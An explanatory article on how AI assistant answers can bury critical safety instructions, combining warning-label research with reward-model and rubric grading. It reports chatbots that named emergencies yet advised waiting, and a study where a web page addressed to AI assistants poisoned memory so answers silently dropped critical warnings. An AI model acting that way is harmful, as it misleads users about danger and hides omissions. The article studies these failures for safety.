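# Buried safety instructions in AI assistant answers: warning research, length bias and how to reward prominence

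## An instruction that is present but easy to miss

People ask AI assistants about medicines, household chemicals, appliances and other things that can injure them. Some of these questions describe a danger the person hasn't recognised, and the answer then needs one instruction that matters more than everything else in it. Two fields of research are relevant to whether that instruction is effective. Warning researchers study how people notice, understand and act on safety messages, mostly on labels and signs. Researchers who work on training language models study how developers grade a model's answers and use the grades to change what it writes. An answer that contains the instruction can get a good grade and still fail a reader who never notices the instruction.

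A user might write that their carbon monoxide alarm keeps beeping and that they have a headache, and ask how to replace the battery. Carbon monoxide is a colourless, odourless gas produced when fuel burns incompletely, for instance in a faulty furnace or a portable generator. *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists headache first among the common symptoms. The agency counts more than 400 deaths and 100,000 emergency-department visits a year in the United States from accidental carbon monoxide poisoning, excluding cases caused by fires.

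The user has decided that the noise is a battery fault, and it may be one. According to *What is your alarm telling you?* (2021), a tip sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association, a continuous set of four loud beeps means that carbon monoxide is present, while a single chirp every 30 or 60 seconds means that the battery is low. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Hear a beep?* (2025) gives the same explanation. "Keeps beeping" could describe either sound. The headache doesn't prove that there is gas in the house, but it is reason enough to leave. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* advises anyone who suspects symptoms to get outside immediately, whether or not an alarm is sounding. If the problem is only a flat battery, the user loses a few minutes and is perhaps embarrassed, but staying to change the battery in a house full of gas can be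 fatal.

When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, CPSC tells people to move to fresh air at once, call the emergency services, do a head count, and stay out until responders let them back in. It also tells them not to look for the source. British advice also says to leave and stay out, but differs on whom to call. NHS's *Carbon monoxide poisoning* directs people with possible symptoms to 111, the NHS advice line, and reserves 999 for signs such as sudden confusion or trouble breathing. *Carbon monoxide*, UK government guidance from 2022, adds a gas emergency number. The *critical instruction* in an answer is the action whose omission or delay could cause serious harm. Here it is to go out to fresh air at once and call the emergency services.

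### Four replies

Reply A is about 400 characters long. In full:

> Go outside now and take everyone in the home with you. Call the emergency services from outside. A carbon monoxide alarm that keeps sounding, together with a headache, can mean that the gas is building up around you. Do not stop to change the battery or look for the source, and do not go back in until the responders say it is safe.

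Reply B has 3,000 characters and begins with the question as the user asked it. It covers the types of battery an alarm may use, how to open the case, how to use the test button, and how to tell a low battery from a unit at the end of its life. The first two sentences of A appear word for word after 2,100 characters. The rest covers where to install alarms and how often to service a furnace. Everything in B is true, and most of it would be useful at another time.

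Reply C has the same sentences as B, but with those two moved to the front. Reply D gives 400 characters of sound advice on batteries but omits the instruction.

| Reply | Length in characters | Where the critical instruction stands | What else the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | At the start | Reasons to leave and to stay out |
| B | 3,000 | After 2,100 characters | Batteries, testing, installation, servicing |
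| C | 3,000 | At the start | The same as B |
| D | 400 | Nowhere | Batteries |

B and C differ only in where the instruction appears. A and C both start with the instruction but differ in what follows it, chiefly in how much. A and D are equally short, but only A has the instruction. A and B differ in both placement and length, so if readers did better with A than with B, we couldn't tell whether placement, length or both caused the improvement.

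### From the text to the reader's action

*Presence* means that the instruction appears somewhere in the answer. A, B and C have it and D does not.

*Prominence* covers the features of the text that make an instruction easy to find: its placement, its formatting and how much other text competes with it. Anyone can measure these without asking a reader. The instruction comes after 2,100 characters of other text in B, but at the very start of A and C. The two sentences take up nearly 30 per cent of A and about 4 per cent of B and C. C therefore has better placement than B but more competing text than A, so a single word like "buried" is too coarse to describe these cases.

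US law on product labels already treats presence and prominence as separate requirements. *Labeling requirements; prominence, placement, and conspicuousness*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), is based on two provisions of the Federal Hazardous Substances Act. One lists the statements that a hazardous substance's label must bear, and the other requires those statements to be prominent and in conspicuous type that contrasts with the other print. The rule turns the second requirement into measurements. On a main panel of more than 30 square inches, the capitals of the *signal word* (DANGER, WARNING or CAUTION, which announces a hazard and its level) must be at least 5/32 of an inch high. A border or blank space must also separate the cautions on that panel from most other printing. A manufacturer who printed every required statement in tiny letters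 among the advertising would satisfy the first provision and break the second, just as reply B includes the instruction but makes it easy to miss.

*Salience* is how likely a reader is to notice the instruction and recognise it as the thing to do. Regulators often define the text they want by its effect on the reader. The pesticide-label rule reproduced by FindLaw requires front-panel warnings to be prominent enough, relative to the other text there, to be "unlikely to be overlooked" in ordinary purchase and use. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, gives advertisers a practical test for a clear and conspicuous disclosure, which is that consumers do not have to hunt for it.

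How noticeable an instruction is depends on who is reading and in what state, so it can't be judged from the text alone. The user with the alarm may be reading badly. The UK government's *Carbon monoxide* lists difficulty in thinking clearly among the common symptoms, and CPSC warns that at high concentrations people can become confused without having had the milder symptoms first. The 2,100 characters before the instruction in B come to roughly 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, and the user is indoors for that time. They may also stop reading before they reach the instruction, because they asked how to change a battery and B explains that long before it tells them to leave.

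*Compliance*, the outcome that warning research measures, means that the reader carries out the instruction. An instruction can be salient and still not be followed. A user may read and understand the first line of A but stay in the house because the alarm has gone off for nothing before or because they do not want a fire engine in the street. Conversely, someone who received D may leave the house because a neighbour told them to. A grader who has only the text can check presence and measure prominence, but learning about salience or compliance requires studying readers.

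### Critical instructions and disclaimers

Many assistant answers end with a line such as "if in doubt, consult a professional". A careless grader might count this as safety advice, but it serves a different purpose from the critical instruction. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a reader who skips the line. A reader who skips "go outside now" may die, while one who skips "consult a qualified technician" after a paragraph on batteries has probably lost nothing.

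Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*. They had a language model review and improve its own answers to medical questions, then trained the model on the improved versions. Their safety prompt first has the model decide whether the question points to a life-threatening or time-critical situation. If it does, the model checks that the answer gives urgent guidance, such as calling the emergency services, "in the first lines". The model turns to a broader list only if it finds no emergency. That list includes telling users that the advice is general and that they should see a professional.

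Wording alone does not always show whether an instruction is critical. That depends on how the instruction relates to the situation and what harm follows if the reader misses it or acts late. For example, CPSC advises people with symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning to contact a doctor immediately after leaving the house and to say that they suspect carbon monoxide. This makes "see a doctor" specific to the situation, and if the doctor isn't told about the suspected exposure, a mild case can be mistaken for flu.

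The distinction matters for grading. Adding "consult an electrician if you are unsure" to D makes the reply sound more careful, but the user is just as likely to stay indoors. Putting several such lines at the top of C pushes the critical instruction down the page.

### How developers grade answers in training

A language model first learns to continue a passage plausibly by training on a very large body of text. That does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further on graded answers. A program can grade answers to some tasks by checking a sum or running code, but no such check exists for a reply to the user with the alarm. The standard alternative is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

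The process begins with pairwise comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Good comparisons are expensive to collect in bulk, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so developers use the ones they have to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the gap between two answers' numbers predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Developers can also have another AI model make the comparisons instead of people.

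Next, during reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant drifts towards whatever earns a high score. The people who made the original comparisons may never have seen an alarm question like this one, or may have compared two replies to it while in no danger and with time to read to the end.

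A newer method spells out what a good answer should contain in a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a grader judges met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics as the reward in training on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). In one version, a *judge model* (a language model that grades answers) checked an answer against each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

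For the alarm question, an essential criterion might read "tells the user to leave the home immediately", and an optional one "explains how to find the right battery type". It is common practice to add up the points for met criteria, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, so answers with different strengths can earn the same reward. Shan and Shao (2026) report in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the developers of production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, increasingly build rubric-like criteria into their training, though they often document this only partially.

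Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group, so only differences in score affect training. Suppose the group for the alarm question consisted of A, B, C and D. If the grader gave A, B and C the same high mark and D a low one, training would steer the assistant away from D but not from B towards A or C. Any small extra credit would break the tie. A grader with a *length bias*, a tendency to let length affect the score independently of quality, would break it in favour of B and C, the two long replies. Points for battery advice would also favour B and C, since they contain that advice and A does not.

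A, B and C all contain the instruction, so a grader who ranks them must credit something else. A grader who ranks C above B assumes that moving two sentences changes what readers notice or do. Ranking A above C is harder to justify. The grader must assume that C's extra 2,600 characters do harm even though they come after the instruction, and must weigh that harm against their usefulness. C answers the question the user asked, and the user will still want a working alarm once the house is safe. The grader also can't reward brevity alone, because D is as short as A.

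## Missing, contradicted or overlooked: how safety advice fails to reach the reader

Reply B can fail a reader at several points, and warning researchers have a standard model for finding them. The *communication-human information processing* (C-HIP) model treats a warning as a message that has to pass through a series of stages between its issuer and the action it calls for. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, point out that processing can stop at any stage on the receiver's side.

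### From source to behaviour

Early versions of the model had a single attention stage, which the fuller version splits in two. The stages of the fuller version are, in order, source, channel, attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and behaviour. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011) reproduces this version in a guide for the US Food and Drug Administration.

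The source is whoever issues the message. Andrews cites evidence that the words "Government Warning" help people detect the warning on an alcohol label sooner, and that trust in the source affects whether people attend to a warning at all. Everything in reply B comes from one source, so the instruction to leave has no more authority than the tip about the test button. General notices that AI is unreliable may not help. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of language models lowered trust in them, particularly when the risks concerned health, but didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on them. Such a notice could make B's reader doubt the whole reply, including the instruction to leave.

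The channel is the medium, here text on a screen. Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere, and *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) cites an experiment in which a voice warning strongly and reliably increased compliance. The user has already heard the alarm but has explained it away. They have to read B's instruction, and on a phone 2,100 characters probably fill more than one screen, so a user who doesn't scroll won't see the instruction.

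Attention switch is the moment when the reader turns from something else to the warning. Wogalter and colleagues say the first requirement of a warning is that people notice it, because those who need it may be busy with another task. They cite experiments in which visual clutter near a warning affected how long people took to detect it. B's reader is looking for how to open a battery case, and the safety instruction has no signal word to draw their attention.

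Attention maintenance means staying with the warning long enough to take it in. A product label is visible all at once, so people notice the warning and then read it. People read a chat reply more or less in order, so B's reader must get through the battery advice before reaching the warning, whose two sentences take a few seconds to read. Most of B's readers probably drop out at this stage or at the attention switch.

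B is also weak on comprehension, though less obviously. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences, and directions for avoiding it. A part can be left out if the others make it obvious. B contains only the first two sentences of A, which are directions. It omits the sentence that connects the alarm and the headache with gas, and that connection isn't obvious to someone who has blamed the battery. They may understand every word and still take the passage for general advice about real alarms. Reply C omits the connection too.

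The user's beliefs also make B's safety advice less likely to persuade them, because B opens by treating the battery as the problem. Past false alarms would make the user even harder to persuade, since Andrews lists them among the things that desensitise people to warnings.

Motivation depends on how the reader weighs the danger against the trouble of acting. The research on frightening messages that Andrews reviews divides this judgment into perceived threat (how bad the harm would be and how likely the reader is to suffer it) and perceived efficacy (whether the action works and whether the reader can do it). Walking out of the house is easy and it works, but B is weak on perceived threat because it gives the reader no reason to think they are in danger.

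Behaviour, the last stage, also depends on circumstances such as snow outside or a sleeping child. Andrews notes that studies of warnings often don't measure behaviour. He cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions, which found that warnings increased safe behaviour, though compliance varied considerably.

The chance that a reader acts is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, where *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the first of the six receiver stages and each later term is the chance that someone who reaches that stage gets through it. Even if nine readers in ten got through each stage, only 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, would leave the house. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows why a change that works may have a modest effect on compliance. Moving the instruction to the front, as C does, should raise the two attention terms and may help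 with beliefs, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation.

### Three failures with different remedies

Advice is *missing* when the answer leaves out the critical instruction, as in reply D. It is *contradicted* when the answer names the danger, or even includes the instruction, but recommends something else. For example, a reply might explain that an alarm and a headache can mean carbon monoxide, then suggest changing the battery to see whether the noise stops. Advice is *overlooked* when the answer includes the instruction and doesn't contradict it, but the reader doesn't notice it or doesn't recognise it as the thing to do, as may happen with reply B.

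Making safety advice more prominent helps only when the advice is present but overlooked. Rearranging D can't add a missing instruction, and giving more prominence to a recommendation to wait would make a contradictory answer worse.

### Missing advice

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions like those people type into search engines to four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They collected almost all of the 888 answers in the last four months of 2024. Fifteen physicians, one per question, graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Depending on the chatbot, 18 to 22 per cent of answers lacked a critical fact or piece of advice, and 5 to 13 per cent were unsafe.

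Some of the missing items were critical instructions. Llama's answer to a parent about a suicidal child advised asking the child directly about any plan, but didn't say to go to the emergency department if the child said yes. Gemini's answer about miscarriage had sections on physical care, emotional healing, memorials and future pregnancy, but nothing about when to seek emergency care.

The physicians' grading scheme also covered overlooked advice. One of its examples of "poor writing" is an overlong answer with a critical item at the very end, where the patient is unlikely to see it. Poor writing was the rarest problem they found, but this is little evidence of how often chatbots bury instructions, because the category also covered rambling and jargon. The physicians also had to read each answer to grade it, so they could only guess what a patient would miss.

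Asking for shorter answers can turn overlooked advice into missing advice. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and varied only what the assistant's memory held about the user. In one condition, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro then recorded, every time, that the user liked very short answers and didn't want warnings. Afterwards, 93 per cent of Gemini's answers and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's missed a critical item, almost always without disclosing the omission. When users had stated a preference for brevity themselves, the answers did not disclose 78 to 96 per cent of omissions. A model that shortens B might therefore produce D instead of A.

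### Contradicted advice

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that might bias the judgement, such as someone playing down the symptoms. Each time, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the right level beforehand.

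The tool chose too low a level in 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies and too high a level in about 65 per cent of its responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home.

In several of the missed emergencies, the tool's explanation described a danger that its recommendation did not reflect. A 36-year-old with asthma was still wheezing after 12 hours and four uses of an inhaler. One response described the condition as "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Another patient's test results met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The response named the condition and stated that it could get worse, but gave the same advice. Ramaswamy describes an asthma response that identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting, in *Research Identifies Blind Spots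 in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

Readers of these answers may have noticed and understood the danger, but they then read that speaking in full sentences or keeping fluids down "is reassuring", which gives them a reason not to seek care. A grader who checked only whether the answer mentioned ketoacidosis would mark that criterion as met.

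The 52 per cent figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis. Of the 33, 28 were about asthma. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. In the paper's peer review file, a reviewer concluded that the tool seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The figure for unnecessary urgency comes from only four scenarios. It was 95 per cent when the message described only symptoms and 34 per cent when it also included measurements or test results.

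The format of the test matters too. It limited the explanation to 150 words, required a single letter for the level of urgency, and told the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases. In the original format, the models rated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions too low 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50 per cent. With the same rewritten messages and a forced letter, it was 21 per cent.

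None of the free answers had told anyone to stay at home. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The language models judging the answers were instructed to score the main recommendation and not the contingencies, so they recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of the answers to these emergency cases found the advice appropriate and safe. Part of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from a conditional plan that a four-point scale can't express, or from a disagreement between doctors about the asthma case. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, whose quoted explanations still appear alongside advice to wait.

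By a keyword count, 60 per cent of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That is often good medicine, but the reader must find the condition, check whether it is met and then act on it. For the user with the alarm, "leave if the headache gets worse" would be a bad instruction even at the top of the reply, because the gas can cause confusion before they decide that the headache is worse.

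A chatbot's confident tone does not help readers spot a bad recommendation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6 per cent were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot had judged less urgent.

### Overlooked advice: the Bean experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people took away from conversations with a model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to choose the healthcare service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed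 on the right service for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right service in 56.3 per cent.

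| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant listed one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right service, and fewer than 44.2 per cent of model users chose it.

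The models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than alone partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Two people with the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, so the critical instruction was missing from the answer rather than overlooked by the user.

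The further drop, from about 70 per cent to under 34.5, is closer to what might happen to a reader of B. In roughly half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant did not list one afterwards. Overlooking the condition is only one possible explanation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Someone who read "meningitis" and settled on "migraine" may have noticed both. In C-HIP terms, that would be a failure of comprehension or belief, which greater prominence might not have prevented.

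The outcome also concerned the name of a condition rather than an instruction. A person can forget the word "meningitis" and still go to hospital. The conversation figures count conditions, so they don't measure how often a model gave the right instruction and the user failed to take it up.

Bean and colleagues did not vary the length of the answers or the order of their contents, so the experiment can't distinguish C from A or B. Their participants were not ill or frightened. The data date from August to October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Better models may ask for the missing symptoms and make fewer wrong suggestions, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

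The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients listed a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Developers therefore need human readers to check whether a reward favours answers that readers can use.

### How people read AI answers

Newer studies have looked at reading more directly. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid workers to ask language models about Wikipedia topics while software used their webcams to estimate which character of the text they were looking at. The final data cover 59 workers and 1,336 questions. On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They read short answers quickly and went back over them, but with long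 answers they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved on more slowly. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer.

A reader who stops partway could miss the instruction in B but not in C. The study may understate how much people skip, because workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and the researchers screened the data partly by how much of the text each worker had looked at. On the other hand, nobody was in danger, webcam tracking is imprecise, and the researchers did not set the length of the answers.

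Order affects more than what people see. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and intentions to buy when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes two effects that could explain this. Primacy makes people more likely to remember and use what they read first, and anchoring makes them rely on it too heavily. B begins with batteries, so both effects would favour the user's mistaken belief. But *First Impressions* changed the order of whole texts and measured opinions. It did not test whether moving two sentences affects whether people leave the house.

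The evidence on length is weaker. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. The researchers did not vary the length themselves, and badly confused students may simply get longer replies. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after the analysis adjusted for length, so what the extra text says may matter as well as how much of it there is.

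Two other studies tested what people remember of text they write with an assistant. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who had written something on their own later scored 0.88 out of 1 for recalling it, compared with 0.38 for people who had written with ChatGPT. One interface that deliberately made the chatbot harder to use raised recall by 0.40 but added about three minutes to the task, which is far too long for someone who should be leaving the house.

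In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people write an announcement or a post with GPT-5.4 and then answer multiple-choice questions about individual facts in their own final drafts. Signs of sustained work on a fact, such as returning to it or revising it, were especially useful for predicting whether the writer would recognise it. By contrast, the user with the alarm only reads the reply, probably once.

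The same kind of question could test B against C if researchers gave each reader one of the two replies and asked straight afterwards what they had been told to do. That would measure salience, though a multiple-choice question might prompt people to recognise an instruction they wouldn't have picked out themselves. To measure compliance, researchers would have to stage a hazard and watch what people did. None of these studies moved a critical instruction within an otherwise identical AI answer and recorded how readers acted. The closest experiments are older ones that moved printed warnings within product instructions.

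## Where a warning is placed

A warning's *position* is where it appears in the text, such as at the top, in the middle or after a paragraph about something else. Its *timing* is when the user reads it relative to the dangerous step. The user with the alarm is already in danger when the reply arrives, so good timing means putting the instruction to leave in the first line.

In a long set of directions, the place where a warning is easiest to find can be far from the step where the user needs it. Suppose a user asks how to clean limescale and black mould off a shower, and the assistant replies with eight steps. The user applies an acidic limescale remover at step three and bleach at step six. If some of the remover is still on the tiles, it reacts with the bleach and gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. The critical instruction is to rinse off all the remover before applying the bleach. This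 instruction would be easy to find at the top of the reply, but the user would read it five steps and perhaps half an hour before needing it.

### Position: what stands in front of the warning

A 1986 experiment comes close to the comparison between replies B and C. For the thesis *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, Strawbridge watched 195 people use an unfamiliar consumer product. The warning was at the top, middle or bottom of the label, with or without highlighting. The critical information came either first in the Warning section or second, after a superfluous statement, an arrangement Strawbridge called embedding. Another group's label had no Warning section and gave the same safety information among the directions for use. Afterwards, Strawbridge asked the participants whether they had noticed, read and followed the warning.

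In every group, the number of people fell at each of those stages. Of the three features, only embedding affected compliance. People who got the superfluous statement first often stopped reading before they reached the important information. Even without embedding, most people didn't comply. Published summaries of the experiment give the best compliance rate as 37 or 47 per cent.

Placing the warning at the top, middle or bottom of the label made no difference, probably because people can see a whole label at once. Within the Warning section, people read in order, and one needless statement was enough to lose some readers. A chat reply is more like that section than like the whole label, so the result favours C over B, though nobody in the experiment read anything as long as B. The result also counts against opening a reply with general cautions, even when the critical instruction comes straight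 after them.

### Timing: meeting the warning at the step

Wogalter and colleagues advise designers to put a warning close to the hazard in both time and space. Part of their evidence comes from experiments with a filing cabinet, which *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) describes in more detail. Participants thought they were helping with a study of how people arrange an office. The furniture included a two-drawer cabinet with a label across the front, which they had to remove before they could open either drawer. The instruction on the label was to load the bottom drawer first, presumably because a cabinet with only its top drawer full can tip over.

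| | Frantz and Rhoades, 1993 | Frantz and colleagues, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the label | 93% | 98% |
| Read at least some of it | 67% | 57% |
| Read all of it | 40% | 0% |
| Complied, at most | 53% | 17% |

Wogalter and colleagues cite the 98 per cent as support for placing warnings on the object itself. But in the same experiment, only 14 of the 84 participants loaded the bottom drawer first, and ten of those had not read any of the label, so at most four can have been following it. The label's style and the task differed between the two experiments, and either could explain why compliance was so much lower in 2000. Nearly everyone noticed the label in both. In terms of the C-HIP stages, blocking the drawer achieved the attention switch, but every later stage still depended on the wording and the reader.

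People can miss a warning near the hazard if it is outside their path. Young and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Smith-Jackson and Durak had 37 people mix what looked like hazardous chemicals. A sign on the wall directly above the workspace told them to wear the gloves and goggles on the table. None of them looked at the sign before starting to mix.

Frantz's doctoral experiments tested what happens when a warning is placed among the steps a user is following. *Product warning labels*, a University of Michigan news article by Pobojewski, reports that 80 undergraduates unblocked a sink with a drain cleaner and treated a plant stand with a wood sealant. They believed the study was about the effect of background music on household tasks, and a hidden camera recorded what they did. Each product had four versions of its label, one modelled on the label used in shops. When Frantz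 moved safety information from its separate section into the directions for use, the share of people who read it rose from 48 to 82 per cent. He described the participants as "highly goal-directed", saying they looked for the part of the label that would help them finish the job and filtered out the rest.

Compliance rose more than reading did. Explicit precautions inside the directions produced six times the compliance of the original label. Only part of that increase was due to location, because the wording had also changed, and explicit wording ("open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area") more than doubled compliance by itself. If the two effects multiplied, location would account for a factor of somewhat less than three.

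Strawbridge's extra group complicates this. Some people read the safety information and could recall it in full afterwards, but failed to comply because they forgot it at the moment of acting. This was more common when the information was among the directions, and a separate Warning section greatly reduced it. So putting a precaution among the directions may make people more likely to read it, but also more likely to forget it once they have. This may be because people read a short label through before they begin, so they have to remember even a precaution printed beside its step until they get there. Someone who reads each step as they carry it out has less time to forget.

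Wogalter and colleagues call the findings on placement within instructions "equivocal", since a warning worked better before the instructions in some experiments and inside them in Frantz's. Both results may hold, because a warning can work better before the instructions than after them, and better still at the step it concerns.

Frantz's results don't support the placement in reply B, even though B puts its safety advice in the middle of the directions, where his participants were most likely to read it. His precautions stood beside the actions they applied to, in text that people needed in order to do the job. In B, the part the user needs is the explanation of how to open the case, and it comes well before the instruction to leave, so the user may already be on a chair with the cover off when they reach that instruction. Frantz's results suggest making the first step of the procedure an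 instruction to go outside and call the emergency services before touching the alarm.

### How manuals sort safety messages

Writers of product manuals have dealt with long documents for decades, and those in the United States have a standard for the safety information in them, ANSI Z535.6. It covers manuals, instructions and other documents that come with a product. The American National Standards Institute published it in October 2006, and the current edition dates from 2023. Such standards are voluntary, but *New ANSI Standard for Product Safety Information in Product Manuals* (Antonecchia, 2007) explains that courts have treated them as a minimum for manufacturers. ANSI Z535.6 lists four types of safety message, which differ in how much of the document each one covers.

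| Type of message | What it applies to | Usual place | In the shower answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental directive | Other safety messages | First page, or ahead of the messages it points to | "Read all eight steps before you start" |
| Grouped | The job as a whole | A separate document, or before the procedure | Open a window, wear gloves, never let the two products mix |
| Section | One section or several steps | At the start of that section | Ahead of the bleaching steps: no remover may be left on the tiles |
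| Embedded | One step or sentence | Inside the step | "Rinse off all the remover, then apply the bleach" |

In the ANSI standard, an "embedded" message is part of the step it protects. Strawbridge's thesis used the word for critical information with something useless in front of it. A writer can therefore embed a warning in a step, as the standard describes, without putting anything useless before it.

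Grouped messages give the user one place to find all the hazards, but people skip them. Antonecchia notes that nothing unrelated to safety should be mixed in with them. *Best Practices for Manuals within Your Product Safety Strategy*, an article in the trade magazine *In Compliance*, acknowledges that users can easily flip past the safety pages at the front. It recommends grouping the warnings under informative headings and dropping generic advice such as keeping the floor clear. Many people don't read the manual at all. In a survey cited in *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010), 59 per cent of 365 people reported reading the manual for the car they drove most, and those readers estimated that they had read about 53 per cent of it. On those figures, the average respondent had read less than a third of the manual.

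Section messages are placed closer to the action. In *Formats for Section Safety Messages in Printed Manuals*, Jensen and Jenrich expect people who look through a manual to at least glance at a message there, but think it is harder to get them to stop and read it.

An embedded warning reaches readers at the right moment, but only if they read the step that contains it. Antonecchia gives the example of a toy that parents can assemble in different ways for children of different ages. If a warning appears only in the directions for one version, parents building another version won't see it, although the hazard may be the same. Similarly, in the shower answer, a user who had descaled the tiles that morning and started reading at the bleach step would miss a warning placed in step three, which introduces the limescale remover.

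The standard does not require any particular type of message. Antonecchia advises manufacturers to combine types when a product is complex or has several hazards, but to avoid excessive repetition, which may lead users to ignore warnings.

### A danger at step six

"Put the warning first" is a good rule for the alarm, but for the shower a writer has to ask what the reader must do and when.

The user has to follow some safety instructions before step one. They should open a window and put on gloves, and in a bathroom with no ventilation they should probably not use both products at all. A warning that first appears at step six comes too late for someone who has no gloves or would have chosen another method. Anything that affects whether to begin or what to have ready therefore belongs at the top.

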